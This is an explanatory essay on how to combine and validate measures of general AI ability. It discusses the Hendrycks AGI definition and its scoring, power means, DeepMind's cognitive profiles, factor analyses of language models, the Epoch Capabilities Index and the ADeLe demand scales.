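The best-known attempt to combine many abilities into one score is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, each weighted 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI.

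The definition is a list of tasks with examples rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can check by hand whether a model can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. One benchmark described in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) is SimpleQA, which consists of very specific factual questions that a model has to answer without the internet. GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of them. Not fixing the questions should keep the definition useful for longer, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

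| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

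Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The tasks include recalling the name of someone the model met the day before and using a format the user taught it earlier in the week. A model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so without a separate memory system it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so these totals shouldn't be taken to describe current models.

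GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so it would be level or ahead under any choice of weights and under all four combining rules. The totals are much more sensitive to how the domains are divided and weighted. If the designers had merged knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one domain and weighted the resulting eight equally, GPT-5 would have scored 47% and GPT-4 19%.

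Khoja and Hiscott call GPT-5 roughly halfway to AGI. It has roughly half the points, but "halfway" may be badly wrong as an estimate of the remaining work. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but expect long-term memory storage to need a breakthrough. The ten points for memory could therefore take longer to gain than all the rest.

Khoja, a co-author of the definition, also estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model above 95% has lost fewer than five points in total, so it must have more than half marks in every domain. A high threshold therefore leaves little room for strength in one ability to offset weakness in another, and at 100% all four combining rules agree.

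*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets the definition as requiring parity in every domain. On that reading, whether a system is AGI depends on its weakest domain, but the percentage given to a system that falls short is the arithmetic mean of its domain scores. A reader could easily mistake that percentage for a measure of how close the system is to meeting the definition.

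### Strengths that stand in for missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a model's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model a huge amount of text at once, such as all the files of a program, and for unreliable recall by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality, and that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

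A buyer might reply that people use notebooks, and that a workaround is good enough if it does the job. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, take a similar view in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They would test an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz no longer measures its memory.

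The buyer is right about a known job, but a claim about memory needs a harder test. If yesterday's conversation fits into today's input, the tester can't tell whether the system remembers it or is rereading it. The tester has to let material build up until the system can no longer reread all of it.

### A stricter family of averages

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets excellent mathematics compensate for having no memory. He proposes to use a whole family of means, often called power means:

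M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. To avoid choosing a single value of p, Fourati averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1. On this measure A still scores 6, while B scores about 4.5.

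He applied the method to the domain scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. His starting total for GPT-5 is 58%, one percentage point above the published figure.

| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range | 7% | 24% |

The 16% in this table is largely an artefact of how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, which would make the product of its scores zero. To prevent this, he replaced each zero with a tiny constant, and his result is consistent with a constant of one millionth of full marks. Recalculating from the published domain scores gives about 15% with that constant, 10% with one a hundred times smaller, and 39% with a constant of 1% of full marks. No practical memory test could distinguish one millionth of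 full marks from zero, and a short test couldn't distinguish 1% from zero either.

Fourati also calculated the effect of raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30% with nothing else changed. The arithmetic mean would gain only three points, while the geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54%. He wanted a measure that behaves like the geometric mean because it rewards developers for fixing the worst weakness.

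The averaged measure can penalize a single weakness very heavily, however. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage, which means full marks in the other nine domains. Fourati's average for it would be below 40%, so a system that scored 40% in everything would rank higher. This ranking is defensible for an assistant that has to follow a project for months, but it makes no sense for someone who just wants a mathematics problem solved.

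Strict rules are also sensitive to how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but completely failed one of the five subskills, working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati took an unweighted geometric mean of the subskills, the reasoning score fell to about 5%. If the list of abilities is detailed enough, every system will probably be unable to do something on it, and every system's minimum would then be zero. Splitting a domain does not change an arithmetic mean as long as the parts keep the same total weight.

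A related problem is that very low scores can dominate a harmonic mean. Fourati lists results that Google published in 2025 for several models on 17 benchmarks. The arithmetic mean is 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 56.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the harmonic means are about 11% and 17%, so the order reverses. About two-thirds of the difference between the sums of reciprocals used to calculate the harmonic means comes from one set of contest problems, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. Both models failed almost all of these problems, so the 0.6-point gap is a poor reason to prefer one of them.

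Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to the 10 to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason for the percentage of visual puzzles solved to equal an average that includes hearing and memory. His better argument is that no single number is enough, so he recommends publishing the arithmetic mean together with stricter means. This at least shows readers how much the result depends on strong abilities making up for weak ones.

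### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues propose no total at all. Their framework, from March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech and actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

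The tester first gives a system a broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties. The tasks should stay private so that the system cannot have trained on them, and independent auditors should check them. They should vary in format and in how difficult people find them. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the tester works out what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty, and the ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

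The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, partly because good tests don't exist yet for many of the faculties it lists. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, say the gaps in testing are largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and announce a $200,000 competition to design tests for these faculties.

Drawing a conclusion from the profile again requires a rule for combining the scores. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the human median in all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real situations. Requiring this means judging the system by the lowest of its ten percentages. Most people would fail this standard. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If the scores followed a normal distribution and every pair had a correlation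 of 0.5, one person in 11 would be.

### What a percentile hides

Percentiles solve part of the problem of units, because a position of 80% means the same thing for memory as for reasoning: the system did better than 80% of the sample. But the distance between two positions depends on how much people differ. Suppose people average 96% on one test with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 60% on another with a standard deviation of 15. If human scores are roughly normal, a system's position would be:

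| System's score | People outperformed, narrow range | People outperformed, wide range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 98% |
| 95% | 16% | 99% |
| 97% | 84% | 99% |

On the test with the narrow range, a system that fails nearly everything has the same percentile as one that answers 90% of the questions correctly. Within that range, two more correct answers per hundred move a system from well below the median to well above it. A reader who saw only the percentiles would think the first two systems were equally bad and that systems two percentage points apart were very different.

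People differ least in the abilities that almost everybody has, such as following a rope through a tangle in a photograph. Machines often lack these abilities. A tester who used only percentiles would therefore lose information where unevenness matters most, and a machine's score would not change if its success rate rose from 10% to 90%. Percentiles also hide differences at the high end, where a person who can repeat 12 digits and S.F., who could repeat 80, would both rank ahead of nearly everyone. Printing the success rate next to each percentile removes most of the problem with almost no extra work.

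### The case for one number

Profiles rank two systems only when one is at least as good as the other in every ability, as GPT-5 was compared with GPT-4. With ten abilities, this will be rare among systems of similar quality. A single score always ranks two systems unless they tie.

Trends are also easier to see in one number. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index estimated from many benchmarks, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 about 162 in June 2026. A reader can plot such scores over time to see whether progress is speeding up. Ten separate lines would show which abilities had improved but be much harder to summarise.

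The strongest argument for writing down the weights and the combining rule is that colleagues can then dispute them. A buyer who can afford only one system has to choose between A and B, and the choice implies a view of how much X and Y matter, even if nobody records it. A buyer who looks at a profile and follows an impression has also combined the scores, but nobody can check how.

### The case against it

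Nobody has a good argument for any particular set of weights for general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and acknowledge that other choices would be reasonable. They also warn that the total score could mislead, and recommend reporting the separate ability scores with it.

Researchers also choose which abilities to include and how to group them. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of their AGI score, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Hendrycks and colleagues also give knowledge of the world its own domain, whereas Burnell and colleagues put it under memory.

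Both lists are based on human abilities, and their categories may not fit machines. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties won't matter for AI systems. They add that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as measuring distances with lasers. Reynolds accepts using a human taxonomy to make sure that a test covers more than one familiar kind of task. But like Hernández-Orallo, he does not assume that abilities that correlate in people also correlate in machines. This objection also applies to profiles, since each entry is an average over tasks that somebody decided to group.

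An average can also hide changes in a system's performance. Reynolds gives an example in which scores rise by 0.2 on half of 100 items and fall by 0.2 on the other half, so the average stays the same. He cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In 32 comparisons, the median change in a model's average score was under one percentage point, but the median of the average change per item was nearly seven points.

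These objections are good reasons to publish the profile and, where possible, the results for individual items. They are weaker reasons not to calculate a total for a particular use, where the work determines how much weight each ability gets. If strengths elsewhere can't make up for a weakness, the tester can set a minimum score for each ability before averaging. A minimum of 4 would exclude B but not A, although their arithmetic means are equal.

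Reynolds illustrates this with an invented law firm that uses an AI system to draft research memos. The firm accepts serious defects in at most 3% of memos after a lawyer has reviewed them. In a test, 1 of 200 memos about termination clauses has such a defect, compared with 18 of 200 about how much notice an employer must give. If 90% of the firm's requests were about termination clauses, the average defect rate would be 1.35%, which is within the limit. But the firm judges the two kinds of request separately, so the evidence supports using the system only for termination clauses.

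## Testing whether a score predicts performance on other tasks

Reynolds's hypothetical law firm could test each kind of memo it wanted written. General ability covers too many kinds of task to test them all, so a claim about it has to rest on results from a few kinds and on some reason to think that these predict results on the others. Psychologists have such a reason for people. A narrow test supports a claim about someone's general ability if, in a population that person belongs to, scores on the test correlate with scores on many other tasks.

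### Correlations among human tests

People with better verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills, better memories and faster mental processing. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by Ilić and Gignac, puts the average correlation among a wide range of human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Researchers have also reported the pattern in orangutans, dogs and deer.

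Factor analysis is a way of accounting for such correlations with a small number of unobserved quantities. The simplest version has only one, g, and splits each test score into two parts:

score = λ · g + remainder

Scores and g are measured in standard deviations from the average. The loading λ is the correlation between a test and g. The remainders of different tests are uncorrelated, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.5, a loading of 0.71 on each test would reproduce all the correlations, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

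Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores that g accounts for, which is half in this example. In real human data, g usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance across a set of tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities, skills specific to one test, and chance.

A set of tests predicts performance on a new test better than a single test does. In the example, one test correlates with the new test at 0.5, while the average of ten tests correlates with it at 0.67. Adding more tests could not raise this correlation above 0.71, because the new test correlates with g at only 0.71.

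### What chess predicts about reasoning

In 2016 Burgoyne and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, and found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning. If the relation is roughly a straight line, two formulas turn a correlation r into a prediction:

average reasoning score = r × chess score

residual spread = √(1 − r²)

A player two standard deviations above average in chess will on average be 0.48 standard deviations above average in reasoning. The residual spread, which is the standard deviation of reasoning scores among people with the same chess score, is 0.97. The table compares these figures with those for a correlation of 0.8, assuming normally distributed scores.

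| Player two standard deviations above average in chess | Correlation 0.24 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning score | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| Residual spread | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| Chance of above-average reasoning | 69% | 99.6% |
| Chance of reasoning at least two standard deviations above average | 6% | 25% |

On the IQ scale, the best guess for this player is 107, and 95% of such players would fall between 79 and 136. For someone the tester knows nothing about, the guess is 100 and the range is 71 to 129. The chess result raises the guess a little and hardly narrows the range. So a strong player probably reasons better than average, but is very unlikely to be as exceptional at reasoning as at chess.

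A correlation also depends on who is in the sample. If a researcher studied only tournament players, whose chess skill varied half as much, and nothing else changed, the correlation of 0.24 would drop to about 0.12. A low correlation among experts is therefore weak evidence that reasoning is unrelated to becoming an expert.

### Why the inference can fail for machines

The g factor describes differences among the members of a population, not a part of any one person, so it cannot be found in one person's results alone. A person can also stop fitting the population's pattern. After S.F.'s two years of practice, the usual relation between digit span and letter span no longer held for him, though it still held for other people.

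Suppose that Deep Blue's chess was five standard deviations above the average player's. The formula would put its reasoning 1.2 standard deviations above average, or at an IQ of about 118. The calculation is correct, but the result is meaningless because the correlation comes from a population of people, who use the same brain for chess and reasoning tests, and Deep Blue was not part of that population.

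A tester could instead calculate correlations across machines, but the answer would depend largely on which machines were chosen. For example, if four systems have levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each is equally good at X and Y, the correlation between X and Y is 1. Adding system B, whose level is 10 on X and 2 on Y, lowers the correlation to about 0.24.

| Population | Correlation between X and Y |
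|---|---|
| The four even systems | 1 |
| The four even systems and B | 0.24 |
| Five copies of each even system, and B | 0.74 |

None of the systems changed between the rows. In the last population, the best-fitting line predicts that B's level on Y is about 8, which is off by 6.

Language models come in families of near-copies. A few companies make most of the leading ones, using similar methods and much the same text, and many smaller developers adapt the same openly available models. When a developer adds data and computing power, scores on most tests go up, which by itself produces a positive correlation between them. That correlation helps predict how the next model made in the same way will perform, but it is much less useful for a model trained differently, such as one whose developer focused mostly on mathematics.

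### A general factor in language models

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models. They began with 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge.

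Within this population, a model's score on one test was a good predictor of its score on another. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, well above the human figure. The average loading was 0.81, so a model two standard deviations above average on the factor would typically be about 1.6 above average on any one test, with a residual spread of about 0.6. These figures nearly match those in the right-hand column of the chess table.

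Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons why the factor is stronger in the models than in people. The tests were long, with a median of 300 items, and a program doesn't get tired. The scores had a median reliability, or consistency, of 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is realistic for the parts of a human IQ test. Dividing the average correlations by these reliabilities gives about 0.75 for the models and 0.6 for people, so random error could explain a little under half of the gap. The tests were also less varied than a full human battery and included no spatial tasks. But human verbal tests, which are also similar to each other, correlate at only about 0.55 to 0.60.

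The sample may be another reason. Ilić and Gignac treated two models as duplicates if they had the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and nearly the same name. Models with different names can still be adaptations of the same original, so the 591 models were far from independent. Less strict filtering, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results, but none of the three samples removed shared ancestry.

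Model size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters and slower after that.

### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac raised the question of ability or achievement in their subtitle but did not settle it. They called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, partly because Gignac and Szodorai had argued earlier that current language models may show only "artificial achievement".

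Scores on all 12 tests would rise together whether larger models are better at working out unfamiliar problems or have simply absorbed more text resembling the tests, so the correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. The equal-preparation method of Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues could help. Researchers could give every model the same training on material relevant to all 12 tests and repeat the factor analysis. If the general factor then shrank a great deal, unequal preparation had probably produced much of it.

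The number of factors is not stable either. Burnell and others (2023) found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor soon afterwards, and think the results most likely differ because the studies sampled different models. Psychologists can build on earlier factor analyses because adult human populations change slowly, but the population of language models can change considerably within a year.

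### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes a single dimension from the start. It gives each AI model one number for capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. An S-shaped curve like the Rasch model's connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI looks for the numbers that best reproduce models' actual scores. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models link the tests they took. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can therefore appear on the same scale, even though the older one would fail nearly everything on today's benchmarks and the newer one would get full marks on the old ones.

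An index like this cannot show that one dimension is enough, because its formula allows only one. With equal numbers of X and Y benchmarks, it would give systems A and B fairly similar scores. Their difference would appear only in the errors, since B would do better than its curve on every X benchmark and worse on every Y benchmark. Anyone using the index for a particular kind of work should therefore check how far models depart from their curves on benchmarks of that kind. A stronger test would leave out all benchmarks of one kind, estimate each model's capability from the rest, and predict the missing scores.

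### What remains after the first factor

In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor left about a third of the variance unexplained. A smaller factor, common to the tests of knowledge and reading, explained part of the remainder. Model size correlated at only 0.11 with this smaller factor.

The remaining third matters more when the models are close together. With a loading of 0.81 and independent remainders, a model that leads another by two standard deviations on the general factor has about a 97% chance of doing better on any particular test. If it leads by only 0.2, the chance falls to about 58%. A general score can therefore separate weak models from strong ones very well but still be of little help to a buyer choosing between two leading models.

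### ADeLe's scales

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, predicts performance using scales that describe what each task instance requires. A tester can therefore estimate a system's abilities without comparing it with other systems. Lexin Zhou, who also led the 2024 study of failures on easy items, developed ADeLe with a large group of AI researchers and psychologists. The preprint is Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

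The method uses 18 rubrics, or written scoring guides. Each describes one demand and its levels, from 0 to 5 and above, and gives three example questions per level.

- Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds.
- Five cover knowledge: everyday life, the natural sciences, the social sciences and humanities, the formal sciences such as mathematics, and applied fields such as medicine and law.
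- Two cover things that make a question harder in other ways. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared before, which matters because of contamination. Volume is how much work there is, so ten easy additions that must all be right score higher on it than one.

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong. For a question with four options it is 75%.

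The supplement to the *Nature* paper bases the levels on how many people can answer correctly, so they don't depend on how well other AI systems do. At level l, a group of 10^l people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who gets the answer right. That is about one person in four at level 1, three in 100 at level 2 and three in 1,000 at level 3. The share falls to about a tenth with each further level.

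Five people rated a sample of questions, then discussed their ratings and agreed on a consensus. Before the discussion, their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the same rubrics, agreed with the consensus at 0.86. Paying people to rate the whole test battery would have been too expensive. GPT-4o gave each of its 16,108 instances 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944. The instances came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

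### From success at each level to an ability

To measure one ability, the tester plots a characteristic curve of a system's success rate against the level of that ability the questions require. Most questions make several demands at once, so a system may fail a question that needs level 2 logic because the question also needs level 5 medical knowledge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a question towards the curve for an ability only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand for that ability. A system's ability is the level at which the fitted curve falls to 50%.

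For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3,785 questions met this condition for knowledge of the natural sciences. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues imagine repeating the 699 hardest of these questions 500 times. The model's average score would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

Eighteen such numbers make up an ability profile, which a tester can compare with the demands of a new question. In the preprint's example, a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the question demands level 4 in the second ability and the system has only level 2.

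Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, from old ones such as Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. Larger models scored higher on knowledge. Models that write out chains of reasoning did better on logic, quantities, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested modelling other minds. In the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on almost every ability.

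### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The ratings can also describe a benchmark before anyone runs a model on it. Zhou and colleagues ask whether a benchmark covers a wide range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure, and whether it requires anything else.

Many of the 20 benchmarks failed at least one criterion. The questions from a Chinese civil service examination, which are supposed to measure logical reasoning, also require a good deal of nearly every other ability except spatial reasoning and written expression. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish among systems whose ability is above that range, or among those below it. Across the whole battery, most questions required no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

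Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study for general readers, notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding. This helps explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason.

### Predictions on new tasks

To test the scales, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict whether each model would answer each question correctly. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the 19 numbers for each question and the model's results. They compared it with two predictors based on the text of the questions, a random forest trained on a standard numerical summary of the words and a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

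Each predictor's score is the chance that it gave a randomly chosen success a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training the predictor | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
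| From tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions about as well as the fine-tuned model. Training took 4 seconds on a laptop for each AI system, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. On new tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions better than both other predictors. Their lead was largest on new benchmarks, where the word summary did slightly worse than guessing, probably because it had learned which wording went with success in the old benchmarks and this no longer helped. The probabilities from the demand ratings were also more accurate throughout. They were off by about 1 percentage point on average on familiar tasks, compared with 3 and 4 for the other two predictors, and by about 4 on new benchmarks, compared with 11 and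 12.

A model's average score, the figure that most benchmark reports give, can't rank questions at all, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The predictions were weakest for o1, a reasoning model, on new benchmarks, which is the kind of case where they would now be most useful. Its AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the test battery, including a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1, so the shortage must be worse for them.

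Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. The number probably comes from the 0.882 for GPT-4o, which is for familiar tasks and isn't the percentage of correct predictions. Accuracy would also be a poor measure for a strong model. Since o1 solved 84% of the battery, predicting success every time would have been 84% accurate.

### How much the eighteen scales add

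In the most informative comparison, reported in their supplement, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained a predictor on that rating alone. The predictor scored 0.729 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its gain over guessing was about two-thirds of the full method's gain on familiar tasks and four-fifths on new benchmarks.

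This fits the strong general factor that Ilić and Gignac found, since success seems to depend largely on one broad kind of difficulty. The profile is still useful because a law firm can't tell from a single rating whether a failure came from missing legal knowledge or from poor logic, and the two have different remedies.

Predictions based on volume, atypicality and unguessability, without the other 16 numbers, scored 0.742 on familiar tasks but only 0.644 on new benchmarks. None of these three is an ability, so a good part of what makes today's benchmark questions predictable is their length, familiarity and number of options.

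The published predictions also do not come directly from the ability profiles. When Zhou and colleagues used a fixed formula to combine the gaps between a model's abilities and a question's demands, the best version, a power mean with an exponent of 0.25, reached 0.757 on the battery, and its probabilities were off by about 11 points. It did better than the arithmetic mean, which allows too much compensation between abilities, and the geometric mean, which allows less. This is some evidence from real results that strengths only partly make up for weaknesses.

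### Difficulty ratings from a language model

The difficulty ratings don't seem to depend on the peculiarities of the model that produced them. GPT-4o, which rated the questions, was also one of the 15 models under test and the most predictable of them, so it may have rated as hard whatever it found hard itself. But when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, the results were almost the same (0.739 on new benchmarks), and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. Even a small Llama model, whose ratings agreed less well with people's, gave a usable 0.714.

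All three raters might still underestimate the difficulty of the same questions, because they learned from human writing and the rubrics describe difficulty in human terms. They would all give a low rating to a question that looks easy to people and to language models but that language models tend to fail. Counting patches in a photograph might be such a question, but the battery contains only text.

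Some of the levels are hard to believe. The preprint suggests that the Sally-Anne task, in which a marble is moved while its owner is away and the test-taker must say where she will look for it, may be at level 4 for understanding other minds. The supplement defines level 4 as something only about three people in 10,000 could do, yet most five-year-olds pass the task. A scale with such errors can still rank questions well enough for prediction, but there is much less support for the claim that its numbers have a fixed meaning for all systems.

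The rubrics stop at "5 and above", and the best models still solve many questions at that level. To make each curve come down, Zhou and colleagues add an invented point of zero success at level 20 and give it half of the total weight in the fit. Ability scores above 5 depend heavily on that point, so differences between the strongest models' scores deserve little trust. Zhou and colleagues plan further rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

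Measured abilities also depend on the test more than the Llama example suggests. Repeating questions doesn't change the curve, but replacing them with questions that combine demands differently could. If the questions in a battery that require hard logic nearly always require hard mathematics too, a model's measured ability in logic will partly reflect its ability in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues accept this and want later versions to use questions that better isolate each demand.

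### Construct validity

Prediction is only part of the case for a claim about ability, because a score can predict well without measuring the property it is named after. The three features that are not abilities, for example, predicted performance well on familiar tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the property in its name. The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955.

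Psychologists look for two patterns in particular. Tests of the same ability should correlate strongly even if their formats differ, and they should correlate less strongly with tests of other abilities, even in the same format. Ilić and Gignac's data show how easily labels borrowed from human psychology can fail. Three of their tests were supposed to measure fluid reasoning:

- HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene
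- a set of school mathematics problems with open answers
- a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems

HellaSwag correlated at only 0.58 and 0.45 with the other two tests, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, which Ilić and Gignac had classed as a reading test. In both HellaSwag and Winogrande, a language model chooses the words that best complete a text, so a test's format probably matters more than the ability it was classed under. The statistical model Ilić and Gignac had planned, with four separate abilities, gave no interpretable solution.

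Before accepting a claim of general ability, a reader should ask:

- Which people or systems supplied the correlations, and does the system in question resemble them in design and training?
- Did the score predict results on whole benchmarks that played no part in producing it? New questions from the same benchmarks are a much easier test.
- How large were the errors? An average correlation of 0.5 leaves a residual spread of 0.87, which is almost as wide as knowing nothing.
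- Did it predict better than something cheap, such as one difficulty rating for each question?
- Do tests with the same label but different formats agree with each other?
- On which kinds of task does the system consistently do worse than the score predicts?
- How much of the tested material, or of material like it, had the system practised?
- Did somebody write the prediction down before seeing the results?
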